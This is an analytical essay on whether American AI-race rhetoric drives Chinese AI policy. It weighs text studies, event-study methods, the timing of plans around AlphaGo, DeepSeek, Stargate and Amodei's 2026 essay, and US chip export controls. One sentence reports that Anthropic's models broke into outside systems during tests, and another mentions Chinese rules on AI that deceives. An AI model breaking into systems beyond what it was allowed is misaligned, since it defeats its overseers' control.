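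The study concludes that anxieties stemming from race narratives have led both countries to invest more in military AI, and that the result could be a self-fulfilling prophecy. This goes beyond its data, which cover articles but not investment. The number of articles may have kept growing after 2017 simply because academics write about whatever their government has just made a priority.

In a fairly small follow-up study, two people could reread the 90 articles that mention the United States and sort each mention by what it refers to: a demonstrated capability, an announced programme, a restriction on China, or a claim that AI is decisive or a race. If very few mentions fell into the last group, even among writers this preoccupied with the United States, that would somewhat weaken the claim, at least for the military. The two readers would also have to extend the sample, which ends in 2022,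 just as talk of a race to AGI was starting to grow quickly.

### What officials mean by "security"

*The US Factor* provides evidence about specialists. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) compared official American, European and Chinese policy documents from 2023 to 2025 to find out what governments mean when they treat AI as a security matter. They used a program to record which words appeared together within a moving 15-word window. The program scored each pair by normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which is 0 if two words appear together as often as chance predicts and 1 if neither appears without the other.

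The word closest to "safety" was "health" in the European texts (0.517) and "robustness" in the American texts (0.383). In the Chinese texts, *anquan* (安全), which means both safety and security, was closest to "stability" (0.242), followed by "evaluation" and "rights". Guo and Zhang conclude that Chinese officials treat AI security as a question of social order. This fits the view that Beijing acts mostly for domestic reasons.

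Their published counts show how the Chinese score arises. *Anquan* was in 2,294 windows, "stability" in 135, and both in 128. The scores imply a total of about 6,200 windows, so chance alone would put the two words together in 2,294 × 135 / 6,200 ≈ 50 of them. They actually met about 2.56 times as often, and

NPMI = ln(2.56) / −ln(128 / 6,200) ≈ 0.94 / 3.88 ≈ 0.24.

The same counts show that the result is based on little text. If the window moves one word at a time, as the figures suggest, it counts each word 15 times, so "stability" occurred about nine times in a Chinese corpus of very roughly 6,200 words. A couple of paragraphs from one regulation could have put it at the top. Many of the most central terms in the Chinese network concern labelling and generated content, which suggests that rules on labelling AI-generated material make up a good part of the sample.

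Guo and Zhang also argue that realists are wrong to see a competition over a single asset, because the three governments are governing different things. I wouldn't expect rules for chatbots to mention an arms race even during one. The analysis doesn't compare documents over time, so it cannot show whether Chinese wording changed after American wording did.

### Counting changes of policy

To find a response, a researcher has to compare a new instruction with the one before it. Chang, Ang and Sun (2026) built a classifier for this in *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment*. Given an earlier and a later passage from Chinese policy documents, it first checks whether they concern the same policy. If they do, it labels the later passage as continuing, expanding, restricting or reversing the earlier one.

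Experts labelled 1,000 pairs to train and test the classifier. Two of them independently labelled the same pairs and agreed with a kappa of 0.527 across the five possible answers. The trained classifier matched the expert labels about as closely (0.524). The two experts found it much harder to agree on the degree of change. In 20 cases both chose continuation, expansion or restriction, but they chose the same one in only seven.

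Chang and colleagues then ran the classifier on pairs of AI-related documents from 1980 to 2024.

| Period | Pairs | Expansions | Restrictions | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993–2002 | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2003–2012 | 716 | 36 | 10 | 0 |
| 2013–2024 | 65,311 | 1,147 | 86 | 18 |

Expansions outnumbered restrictions by under 4 to 1 in the second period and over 13 to 1 in the third, but this cannot show that Beijing sped up, because "expansion" covers stricter obligations as well as more money or wider coverage, and "restriction" covers looser obligations. A new duty to label AI-generated videos and a new computing centre both count as expansions. Chang and colleagues say the counts contradict the Western picture of steadily tightening rules, which is hard to accept when most tightening would count as expansion.

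The growth is also less clear than it looks from the raw numbers. In central government documents alone, expansions made up 7.6% of pairs in both 2003–2012 and 2013–2024, though the earlier figure comes from only about 15 expansions. The count is sensitive to classifier errors too. The classifier labeled 93% of the pairs from the last period as unrelated. If it mislabeled just one unrelated pair in 50 as an expansion, that would produce around 1,200 false expansions, more than the total it reported.

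The results are more useful for choosing which documents to study. The classifier found a change of direction in 9.7% of national pairs and 7.6% of ministerial ones, but in only 1.6% of provincial pairs. Provinces mostly continue existing policy, so a response to Washington should appear first in central documents. Detecting one would also require much shorter periods, because a single block from 2013 to 2024 includes AlphaGo, the 2017 plan, the chip controls and ChatGPT.

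### AGI in the plans

China's main AI policy of recent years is the AI+ Initiative, which the State Council published in August 2025. According to *Коммунисты и ИИ* (2026), a column in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, the initiative's main targets are for AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70% penetration across the economy by 2027 and 90% by 2030. These targets concern the use of AI, and China could meet them with ordinary models without coming near AGI.

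The Party's recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030) are similar in spirit. *AI push moves innovation into everyday life* (2026), from the Chinese state news service ECNS, reports that the recommendations name quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion energy, brain-computer interfaces, embodied AI (AI in robots and other machines) and 6G as new drivers of growth. They also call for self-reliance in chips, algorithms and data. AGI is not among the named industries. That is suggestive, but the list is a small part of a national plan, and AGI could still appear elsewhere in it.

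Matt Sheehan, one of a dozen experts consulted for *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), said that Xi sees AI as something that enables a huge number of industries. According to Sheehan, Americans fit every new result into a story about how close AGI is and China's leaders don't, although AI is by far the technology that matters most to them. A September commentary by Zhou Li (2026), *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, fits this description. Zhou describes a fierce international contest over models and electricity but still defines AI as first of all an advanced tool that people made.

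AGI's absence from the list of industries is hard to interpret because the list includes embodied AI. Zilan Qian, whom Thompson quotes, found that Chinese scientists tend to imagine AGI arriving slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world, while Americans more often expect software that rapidly improves itself. If Qian is right, funding for robots could be industrial policy, a route to AGI, or both, and a search for the terms Americans use would miss it.

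The usual Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能 (literally "general artificial intelligence"), can also mean general-purpose AI of the kind already on sale. *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (Su Ruolin and Jia Kai, 2025), an article on why nuclear weapons are a poor analogy for AI, uses the term for existing technology "represented by" large language models. *人工智能生存性风险* (Yao Xu and Zhang Ao, 2024) uses it for something that nobody has yet built, and the journal's English abstract translates it as "artificial general intelligence".

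A translator who always writes "AGI" will make Chinese officials appear to be pursuing it when they may only want better chatbots, while one who always writes "general-purpose AI" will miss any official who does mean AGI. Coders should decide from the context, including whether the passage treats the technology as existing or as a future possibility, and whether it mentions superintelligence or human-level ability nearby. If the context doesn't settle it, they should record the passage as ambiguous and report the results under both readings.

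### Not racing, or not saying so

The simplest reading of these plans is that the Chinese state wants AI used in factories, hospitals and offices, rather than to race to AGI. It repeatedly states this aim in documents that its own officials have to follow. Hiding its real priority from them would make that priority harder to achieve, because provinces and companies follow published plans.

The other reading is that a secret programme would not appear in public plans. The Manhattan Project wasn't in the federal budget under its own name. Victor (2024), a former senior China analyst at the Pentagon, notes in *China's Thickening Information Fog* that China has been a "hard target" for American intelligence since 1949. None of the text studies could detect a secret programme. *The US Factor* used only open articles, and the collection behind the policy-change classifier excludes classified and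 internal Party material by design.

People who hold the second view need to say what other evidence they would expect to see. For example, large computing centres need power lines and chips, and researchers who join secret projects usually stop publishing. Without any such evidence, the absence of AGI language modestly supports the first view rather than the second.

Chinese companies' interest in AGI complicates both readings. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute thinks Chinese firms are more serious about AGI than most people believe, though he told Thompson that this was a minority view. DeepSeek and Moonshot both say AGI is their goal, and a leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting shows DeepSeek's founder committed to building it. But the firms may simply be copying OpenAI, and a company's ambition is a state response only if the state funds it, directs it or removes obstacles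 to it. The leak also suggests that private Chinese statements about AGI can be bolder than public ones.

### The *Qiushi* article on an "intelligence explosion"

In mid-November 2026, *Qiushi* published an article that seemed to break the pattern. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the article warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, but it did not call for slowing down.

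Analysts disagree about how much authority the *Qiushi* article has. Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Others may read it as the journal's own view, with no change of policy behind it. Both readings can be true, because *Qiushi* belongs to the Central Committee and its editors would be unlikely to print something the leadership found unacceptable, but the journal also prints Xi's speeches, which carry much more weight than articles by anyone else.

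A later commentary gives the cautious view some support. On 27 November, Qiushi's website (2026) published *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系*, which recommends a mid-November article on AI governance, probably the same one. The commentary repeats Xi's call for human control and calls for "red lines" on safety, but it doesn't mention an intelligence explosion. If the leadership had adopted the phrase, the commentary would have been a natural place to use it, though eleven days is a short time for a new line to spread.

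It is also unclear how much of the warning came from abroad. The British mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965, and American AI researchers use the phrase constantly. The Chinese term, 智能爆发, is vaguer, and some Chinese readers take it as an "intelligence burst", which could just mean rapid progress. The 2025 safety framework of China's internet regulator, quoted in Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026), had already warned of sudden leaps in intelligence and of AI "competing with humanity for control". *Qiushi*'s writer could have got the idea from the regulator, whose staff may have got it from foreign researchers.

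Even if the phrase did come from America, the *Qiushi* article uses it to warn about AI itself, which is a reason for both countries to be careful rather than race. A coder who put the article and American race talk under "AI as a decisive danger" would record the article as a Chinese echo of that talk, when it might support the opposite view. Another possible explanation is that Beijing wanted Americans to read the article, which came out three days before Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen, where AI was on the agenda.

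### What would count as a response

Good evidence would be an internal or authoritative Chinese text that cites the American framing, followed by an instruction that differs from the previous one. A citation alone is only a verbal reply, but without it the new instruction could be a response to almost anything. Several recent texts come close but fail to meet one of these two requirements.

In late September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The change is unusually useful for studying framing because renaming a technology doesn't change what it can do, although reactions could also reflect the safety agreement with AI companies that Washington announced the same day. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) describes one reaction, a journal article by the scholar Jiang Yuhao.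 Jiang cited the American term directly and argued that a new name would not fix AI's failure to raise productivity outside the technology sector. The article illustrates a null result in a text because it cites the American framing but dismisses it, though it is one scholar's opinion and not a policy decision.

Fu Xiaoqiang, who heads a think tank linked to China's intelligence services, has more standing. In November 2026, Fu wrote on the front page of *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Central Party School. According to Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026), Fu wanted less dependence on foreign technology, stockpiles of strategic materials and faster lawmaking on AI, which is close to a programme of action. But Fu's grievance was that unnamed countries use their technological lead to contain rivals, by cutting supply chains and applying their laws abroad. This is a complaint about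 actions, and it would make sense even if American officials had never mentioned a race.

The angriest reaction to American rhetoric was unofficial. In September 2026 Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote on a personal blog that Anthropic controlling AGI would be as grave as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* connects this to harsh criticism of the Chinese system by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Liu cited fear of one company's dominance as a reason for staying at DeepSeek. If many engineers feel this way, American rhetoric could speed up Chinese AI without any official reacting to it, and a study of government documents would miss the effect.

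| Text | Standing | What it reacts to | New instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang Li's military article, 2017 | Defence-industry author | American programmes | None |
| Jiang's journal article, 2026 | Scholar | American wording | None |
| Fu's *Study Times* article, 2026 | Think-tank head in a Party newspaper | Restrictions on technology | Proposed only |
| Liu's blog post, 2026 | None | Anthropic | None |
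| *Qiushi* article, 2026 | Central Committee journal | Danger from AI itself | None known |

Here is an invented example of a text that would pass. A US president calls AGI a decisive weapon in March. In June a Chinese ministry quotes the speech in a notice telling national laboratories to move a fifth of their computing time from industrial projects to training the largest possible models. In its notice the previous year, the ministry had asked for more industrial projects. A researcher would still want to see earlier drafts, because officials sometimes quote a foreign threat to justify what they already planned. If a draft from January already included the shift, the speech did not cause it.

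Finding no such text would count against the claim only to the extent that Chinese directives normally cite the foreign speeches that influenced them. Researchers could check this in a field where the cause of a Chinese decision is already well known, such as retaliation against American tariffs, by counting how often the resulting orders quote American officials. For AI, the policy-change classifier could pick out the few hundred central documents that seem to change policy. People who read Chinese could then record the reason each one gives, such as a speech, a chip ban, a new model or a shortage of workers.

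## Timing of Chinese policy and investment, and the problem of new AI capabilities

Chinese documents seldom name the foreign speech that influenced them, so people arguing about the self-fulfilling claim often rely on dates. For example, someone in Washington calls AI a race, Beijing announces a plan a few weeks later, and a commentator presents the plan as a response. An event study is a stricter version of this argument that compares an outcome just before and just after dated events and tests whether the change is larger than those that occur without an event.

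### Measuring a change around a date

Event studies are common in finance, where the outcome is usually a share price. The researcher needs a model of what the price would have done anyway, such as

expected return = α + β × market return,

and estimates α and β from the months before the event. Suppose a Chinese chip designer's shares normally move 1.2 times as much as the market (β = 1.2) and have no drift of their own (α = 0). On the day after an American speech, the market rises 1% and the shares rise 4%. The model predicted 1.2%, so the abnormal return is 2.8 percentage points.

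Traders react within minutes, so the window around the event can be as short as a day, and little else is likely to happen in it. But share prices only reflect what investors expect. A Chinese firm's shares may rise because investors expect new Chinese subsidies, or because they expect the US government to soon stop the firm's American competitors from selling in China.

Government spending moves more slowly, so researchers fit a trend to it instead. This method, the interrupted time series, uses an equation such as

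*Y*ₜ = *a* + *b*·*t* + *c*·*D*ₜ + *d*·(*t* − *T*)·*D*ₜ + *e*ₜ.

Here *Y*ₜ is spending in quarter *t*, *T* is the quarter of the speech, and *D*ₜ is 0 before the speech and 1 from then on. The trend before the speech is *a* + *b*·*t*. The coefficient *c* measures a sudden jump, *d* measures a change in slope, and *e*ₜ is everything left unexplained.

Suppose a spending index starts at 100 and rises by 2 points a quarter, reaching 116 at the time of the speech in quarter 8. Eight quarters later it is at 140, a rise of 24 points. The index would have reached 132 on its earlier trend, so the model attributes only 8 of those points to whatever changed around quarter 8.

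The method's main weakness is that it can't separate the effect of a threat framing from the effects of other events in the same quarter. A chip ban, for example, would produce the same 8 points. If the only reliable spending figures are annual, a researcher may also have only eight or ten of them from which to estimate four coefficients. Because each year's budget resembles the last, those figures contain less independent information than their number suggests.

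The window is harder to choose for policy than for share prices, since Chinese officials spend months or years drafting a major plan. If a plan appears three weeks after a speech, officials had almost certainly started drafting it before the speech. A window of a year would allow for drafting, but it would also include several other speeches, a dozen new models and probably a new export rule. Researchers would do better to find out when officials decided to start drafting and use that date.

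### How often a match is a coincidence

Suppose the central authorities issue eight major AI documents a year, scattered at random. (Eight is an assumption, and the answer depends on what counts as major.) A 30-day window then contains 8 × 30/365 ≈ 0.66 documents on average, and the chance that it contains at least one is

1 − e^(−0.66) ≈ 0.48.

So even if Beijing ignored every American speech, about half of them would have a major Chinese AI document in the following month.

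| Window after the speech | Chance of at least one document |
|---|---|
| 7 days | 14% |
| 30 days | 48% |
| 90 days | 86% |
| 1 year | More than 99.9% |

Short windows produce fewer false matches, but they are only useful for studying quick responses such as press statements, because national plans take longer than a week to write.

It also matters who picked the speeches, and when. If a researcher lists ten speeches in advance, with windows that don't overlap, chance alone should produce about five matches. Eight or more would be worth taking seriously, since that would happen by chance only about 4% of the time. But if a commentator looks back over the same ten speeches and picks out one striking match, it is not evidence of an effect, because the chance of finding at least one match is about 99.9%.

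Chinese AI policy documents cluster around the annual session of the legislature in March, the World AI Conference in July and the national cybersecurity week in September, so some will follow a speech by coincidence. To estimate how often this happens, a researcher can take a few hundred placebo dates, on which nobody made a notable speech, and count how many are followed by a document within the same 30-day window used for speeches. If the share is 45% for placebo dates and 50% for speeches, the speeches probably had no effect. The placebo dates should match the speeches by season, so that a speech on 1 July is compared with early July in other years. The researcher can also check a placebo outcome, such as Chinese documents on biotechnology. If these also increase after speeches about AI, the cause is probably something broader than talk of an AI race.

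### AlphaGo, the White House reports and the 2017 plan

The New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council published on 20 July 2017, is a good case for dating a policy decision because officials explained how they wrote it. Li Meng, a vice-minister of science and technology, described the process at a briefing the next day (transcript in State Council Information Office, 2017). In July 2016, about a year before publication, the engineer Xu Kuangdi and other members of China's academies proposed a major national AI programme. The leadership quickly accepted the idea and decided to draft a plan. Two ministries and the Chinese Academy of Engineering led the drafting, which involved several hundred experts, and the Politburo Standing Committee reviewed the result.

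Li was looking back on a success and may have made the story neater than it was, but an earlier document supports it. Fudan University's *Dean Feng was elected as the expert of the compilation group*, a notice dated 1 September 2016, describes the first meeting of the expert committee. By then, the science ministry had commissioned a strategy for leading in AI by 2030. The notice lists the committee's research directions, including big data, group intelligence, reasoning across media, human-machine hybrids and unmanned systems. All five reappear in the opening pages of the State Council's plan.

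| Possible trigger | Date | Relative to the decision to draft |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol | March 2016 | 4 months before |
| Three-year AI programme by four Chinese agencies | May 2016 | 2 months before |
| White House reports on AI | From October 2016 | 3 months after |
| AlphaGo beats Ke Jie | May 2017 | 10 months after |
| Putin's "ruler of the world" remark | September 2017 | After publication |
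| Eric Schmidt's forecast that China would dominate | November 2017 | After publication |

If American talk of an AI race with China began only with this plan, as most histories say, it cannot have caused the plan.

AlphaGo fits the dates much better. The program won its match against Lee in Seoul on 15 March 2016. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), people had thought Go was safe from machines for at least another decade. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) lists several signs that the result mattered in China. Searches for "artificial intelligence" on Baidu, the main Chinese search engine, had their biggest spike of 2016 just after the match. In April, military thinkers held a workshop on what the result meant for command decisions. Two professors who had advised on the State Council's plan called AlphaGo a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked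 Washington in 1957.

The search data are close to an ideal event study, with daily figures, an exact date and a quick response, but they measure only public curiosity. The professors' testimony is more relevant, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Ding took it from a New York Times article, and Quartz reported the same interviews, in which the two advisers remained anonymous. According to Quartz, they said only that the defeats played a role. Later writers have repeated the Sputnik comparison so often that two interviews can look like a consensus.

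Sources disagree about which AlphaGo match was China's "Sputnik moment". The Council on Foreign Relations applies the phrase to Lee Sedol's defeat in 2016, while *AI Superpowers*, by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, applies it to Ke Jie's in 2017. By the time Ke lost, the experts had been drafting China's 2017 AI plan for most of a year, so his defeat cannot have prompted the plan, though it may have helped win support for it.

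Other scholars emphasise the three reports on AI that the Obama administration published in late 2016. In Boston Global Forum's *How China tried and failed to win the AI race* (2019), Ding and the defence analyst Elsa Kania name them as a second trigger, after AlphaGo. Kania was also one of the two analysts who accused Beijing of copying the reports, in *China Is Using America's Own Plan to Dominate the Future* (2017). The reports came out after the expert committee had met, so they did not start the drafting either. But they could have influenced it over the next nine months, and Li said the drafters had studied foreign plans. According to Li, the main lesson the drafters took was how much other countries and companies valued talented people.

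According to Kania, Chinese readers of these reports expected an American national strategy that never fully materialised. This resembles part of the self-fulfilling claim, since a false belief about American intentions may have made China hurry. But the belief came from sober research papers that attracted more attention in China than in the United States. If Beijing can misread such documents, calmer speeches would not remove the problem. Ding also warns that Americans may tend to assume Chinese officials react to events as Americans would.

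Domestic politics can explain much of China's AI plan without any foreign trigger. Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017) disagree among themselves about how much in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*. Rogier Creemers sees the plan as ordinary Chinese development planning, aimed at problems such as the cost of healthcare in an ageing country. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster think a declining science ministry used AI to stay relevant. Kania puts more weight on international competition.

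The earlier three-year programme supports the domestic explanation. China Daily's *China unveils three-year program for artificial intelligence growth* (2016) names the four agencies behind it, and CSET, which translated the programme, describes it as one of China's earliest national strategies for the AI industry. The programme appeared ten weeks after Lee Sedol's defeat, but it was part of "Internet Plus", an initiative from 2015, so work on it had probably begun before the match. Ding notes that the 2017 plan then put its implementation office under the science ministry and left out the other three agencies. The agencies seem to have been competing for control of AI policy, which would explain why China needed another AI plan so soon.

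The plan prominently describes AI as a new focus of international competition and says the main developed countries are rushing to issue strategies to protect their competitiveness and security. It is better evidence than most because it is an authoritative text that cites foreign behaviour as a reason to act. But it cites only plans and policies, and does not mention any speech or claim that AI is decisive. When asked at the briefing whether China meant to challenge American dominance, Li said the plan was not aimed at any country. Li also told reporters that experts generally expected human-level AI only around 2050, so the planners do not seem to have been pursuing AGI.

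AlphaGo probably raised the priority of work that Chinese planners were already doing. AI was not among the fifteen science "megaprojects" that Beijing announced in July 2016. The government added it as a sixteenth in February 2017, after both AlphaGo and the White House reports. Local governments also acted before the national plan came out on 20 July 2017. Ding reports that Tianjin announced a $5 billion AI fund a month earlier. A study of spending that used the plan's release date as its event would therefore find part of the effect before its supposed cause.

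### November 2024 to January 2025

American race talk was much louder by late 2024, and this time the possible causes arrived almost together.

| Date | Event | Days before the Bank of China's plan |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2024 | The US-China Commission recommends a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI | 65 |
| 2 December 2024 | Washington tightens its export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment | 52 |
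| 20 January 2025 | The Chinese company DeepSeek releases its R1 model | 3 |
| 21 January 2025 | OpenAI and partners announce Stargate, a plan for up to $500 billion of American data centres | 2 |
| 23 January 2025 | The Bank of China announces one trillion yuan of support for the AI industry | 0 |

The state-controlled Bank of China announced a five-year programme of loans, bonds and investments worth a trillion yuan (about $140 billion) two days after the Stargate announcement. A large bank can hardly design such a programme in two days, so the close timing and the similar order of magnitude of the sums are weak evidence that Stargate caused it. Stargate may have affected the date of the bank's announcement, or perhaps the size of the headline figure.

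The time the bank spent preparing its programme determines which of the other events could have caused it. If preparation took between four days and seven weeks, R1 and Stargate came too late, but the Commission's recommendation and the export controls are both possible causes. If it took about nine weeks, only the recommendation is possible. If it took longer, none of the four American and Chinese events caused the programme. This is a serious possibility, because ten weeks would not be long to prepare a programme of this size.

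The Commission has no money to spend on AGI, so its recommendation on 19 November consisted only of words and changed nothing about American technology. A clear shift in Chinese policy afterwards would therefore have been strong evidence for the self-fulfilling claim. But the export controls followed thirteen days later, and any shift after that could have been a response to either.

DeepSeek released a preview of R1 on 20 November, one day after the Commission's report. The timing was a coincidence, since DeepSeek could not have built a reasoning model in a day. But a mechanical search for Chinese AI activity after American threat framings would count the preview as a response.

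R1 was itself an unusual capability shock, because the surprise was about China. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) argues that the model revealed how much of the competition had been happening out of view, rather than changing it. Chinese officials and bankers could have concluded from it that Chinese firms were good enough to be worth backing. The Chinese bank's money would then reflect confidence rather than the fear that, according to the self-fulfilling claim, makes China spend.

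In a monthly series, R1, Stargate and the bank's plan all fall in January, so a regression cannot estimate separate effects for R1 and Stargate. Daily data separate the two by one day, which helps with share prices but not with policies that take weeks to prepare. To learn whether either event influenced the bank's plan, a researcher would need access to its drafts or to the people who wrote them.

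### The exchange of September 2026

On Saturday 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for AI companies to slow down. He also used a threat framing, writing that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger for the United States and the world". The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) and other reports describe a burst of Chinese statements over the next two days. These statements fall into two groups, depending on whether they would have appeared without the essay.

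| Chinese text | Date | Would it have appeared anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| *Global Times* editorial | 13 September | No, it attacks the essay |
| Foreign Ministry statement | 14 September | No, it answers a question about the essay |
| Commerce ministry comment | By 14 September | No, it concerns the essay |
| Article by Chen Yixin, minister of state security | 12 or 13 September | Almost certainly |
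| Update of the AI Safety Governance Framework | 14 September | Yes, it comes out every September |

The *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. At the Foreign Ministry's Monday press conference, spokesperson Guo Jiakun said "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry also responded. These verbal replies show that an American company head's words can reach at least two Chinese ministries over a weekend, but none of them announced a change of policy.

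A coder has to attribute statements carefully. Mint attributes the Cold War phrase to the Foreign Ministry. But the phrase does not appear in Guo's statement as quoted by Chen Qingrui (2026) in the *Global Times* article *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, and the Korea Times attributes it to a *Global Times* editorial. A coder who misattributed the phrase to the ministry would record a tabloid's language as a government position.

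Chen Yixin's article would be the most important of the five if it were a reply, because the minister runs China's main civilian intelligence service. Chen called AI a new arena of strategic rivalry and accused "certain nations" of using their lead to hold others back, but also called for broad international cooperation and faster work on a system to control AI's security risks. Știrile ProTV, a Romanian broadcaster, reports that the article appeared in the state journal *China Cyberspace*, and ministers do not usually write and clear signed journal articles overnight. The sources also disagree about whether it came out on Saturday or Sunday. If it was Saturday, the article appeared at about the same time as the essay.

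The Framework is easier to classify. China's internet regulator published the first version on 9 September 2024 and the second on 15 September 2025, so anyone could have predicted the date of the third to within about a week. The third version's new material covers AI that acts on people's behalf, operates in the physical world or deceives. These are changes in the technology that the drafters would have known about long before Amodei wrote.

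Even the real replies may have been prompted by Amodei's policy demands rather than by the threat framing. He asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. The *Global Times* complained mostly about these "containment provisions". Beijing might have been just as angry if he had made the same demands without mentioning a Chinese lead.

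Other events that month could have affected Beijing's tone. A few days before the essay, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" copying of American models. On 9 September Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into outside systems during tests. Donald Trump told reporters on the Sunday that "whoever wins AI, wins", a purer threat framing than anything in Amodei's essay. He was due to meet Xi Jinping on 24 September with AI on the agenda, so both governments had reasons to set out their positions beforehand.

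Guo's statement can be attributed to the essay only because a reporter asked about the essay. A Chinese policy change later that autumn would probably have no such explicit link. A 30-day window from 12 September includes the planned summit and Washington's switch to the term "Super Intelligence", and a ten-week window also includes the *Qiushi* article on an intelligence explosion.

### ChatGPT and Mythos as tests

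Sudden advances in AI capabilities make it harder to test whether threat framings are self-fulfilling, but researchers can also study these advances as causes of Chinese policy. If Beijing reacts strongly to new systems regardless of what Americans say about them, American speeches can explain less of its response.

On 25 November 2022, China's internet regulator and two ministries signed rules on "deep synthesis", the technology behind deepfakes and other generated media. OpenAI released ChatGPT five days later, on 30 November. The agencies published the rules eleven days after that, so the publication date alone makes them look like a quick reaction to ChatGPT.

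The draft rules on generative AI of 11 April 2023 are a much better candidate. They appeared a little over four months after ChatGPT and covered services that generate text and images for the public, so their subject clearly matched the shock. On 28 April the Politburo called for attention to the development and risks of 通用人工智能, a term that can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. The final rules followed in July and were less strict with companies than the draft.

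China's first clear policy response to ChatGPT was to regulate products like it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the government had just concluded it was in a race for a decisive weapon. The Politburo's statement could be consistent with a race, but the export controls of October 2022 and the growing American talk about AGI could also have caused it. Since rules for chatbots are probably a response to chatbots, a document's subject can help distinguish between possible causes when its date can't.

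The Chinese response to Mythos, an Anthropic model released in the spring of 2026 that finds security flaws in software, was closer to racing. By May, JPMorganChase reported, some people in China were calling it a "reverse DeepSeek", meaning that an American model had now unpleasantly surprised China. According to Mint, Beijing reacted with alarm and pushed Chinese companies to match the technology, and in August the company Z.AI said it had done so. The self-fulfilling claim predicts this behaviour, but the apparent cause was what the model could do. A government whose banks and power grid run on vulnerable software has reason to worry about such a tool even if its makers never call that country a threat.

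The case has weaknesses. Mint doesn't mention a directive or budget, so the size of the push is unclear. The developer's language also plays some part in any capability shock of this kind, because outsiders learn about a hacking model largely from its developer, who may describe it in alarming terms, whereas everybody could watch AlphaGo win. One could compare Mythos with a model of similar ability whose developer said little about danger or China. If Beijing pushed its companies equally hard in both cases, the developer's language probably made little difference.

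Z.AI's co-founder Tang Jie told employees in July that the company would spend two years working on AI that can improve itself. This is closer to a race for superintelligence than anything in a Chinese state plan, but the decision was a company's. Amodei's essay cannot explain it, because the essay came out two months later. Tang's plan also promised billions of dollars for safety work.

### Dates that would favour words over capabilities

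Threat framings and sudden advances in AI capabilities tend to occur together because new systems prompt discussion. To separate their effects, a researcher needs cases in which only one occurred.

| | No capability shock | Capability shock |
|---|---|---|
| **No new threat framing** | Placebo dates | AlphaGo, March 2016 |
| **New threat framing** | The Commission's recommendation, November 2024 | Stargate and R1, January 2025 |

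The effect of threat framing is China's response to framing without a capability shock, minus its response on placebo dates. The effect of new capabilities is calculated the same way, using shocks that occur without framing. A large Chinese response followed AlphaGo, whereas nobody has identified one that resulted from the Commission's recommendation. This suggests that capabilities have the larger effect, but there is only one case of each. China's domestic plans may also explain the response after AlphaGo, and the December export controls make it hard to isolate the effect of the recommendation.

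If American threat framings themselves cause Chinese policy responses, Chinese officials should start drafting new plans soon after those framings, even in months with no important new model or chip rule, and more often than after placebo dates. Capability shocks that nobody described as part of a race should prompt little response. Responses should also weaken when the framing weakens. White House officials played down the idea of imminent AGI in 2025 while models kept improving, so the Chinese government's interest in AGI should have grown more slowly that year than in 2024 if it responds to American rhetoric, but kept growing if it responds to the technology.

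A researcher should write down the framings, the lag and the outcome before looking at any Chinese dates, because there are enough speeches and documents to match almost any theory. Even then, few cases will separate the effect of a threat framing from the effect of a change in US policy. The Commission's report called for an AGI Manhattan Project only thirteen days before the December export controls changed the chip rules. In that time, Chinese leaders could have held a meeting or commissioned a study but not finished a national plan, and Beijing rarely publishes the records of its meetings.

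## Separating the effect of words from the effect of export controls

Washington has changed its limits on chip sales to China every year since 2022, and American officials have talked about an AI race the whole time. A researcher has to work out how the chip rules affected Chinese policy before measuring the effect of the officials' words.

### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the export control rules. Before 2022 it mostly targeted individual companies such as Huawei through its Entity List, which names organisations that American firms may supply only with a licence. In October 2022 it restricted exports of whole classes of chips to all of China. The chronology below follows Caixin Global (2025) and two Congressional Research Service reports, *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) and *Legal Authority for Export Controls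 and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), and adds the latest rule.

| Date | What Washington did | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | Restricted advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and chipmaking equipment | Tighter |
| 17 October 2023 | Restricted the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first rule | Tighter |
| 2 December 2024 | Added fast memory chips and more equipment, and put 140 entities on the Entity List | Tighter |
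| January 2025 | Restricted sales through third countries (BIS later said it would not enforce this) | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Required a licence for the H20, a weaker chip made for China | Tighter |
| August 2025 | Approved H20 sales in return for 15% of the proceeds | Looser |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Opened sales of the much stronger H200, case by case and with a 25% tariff | Looser |
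| November 2026 | Restricted Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centres | Tighter |

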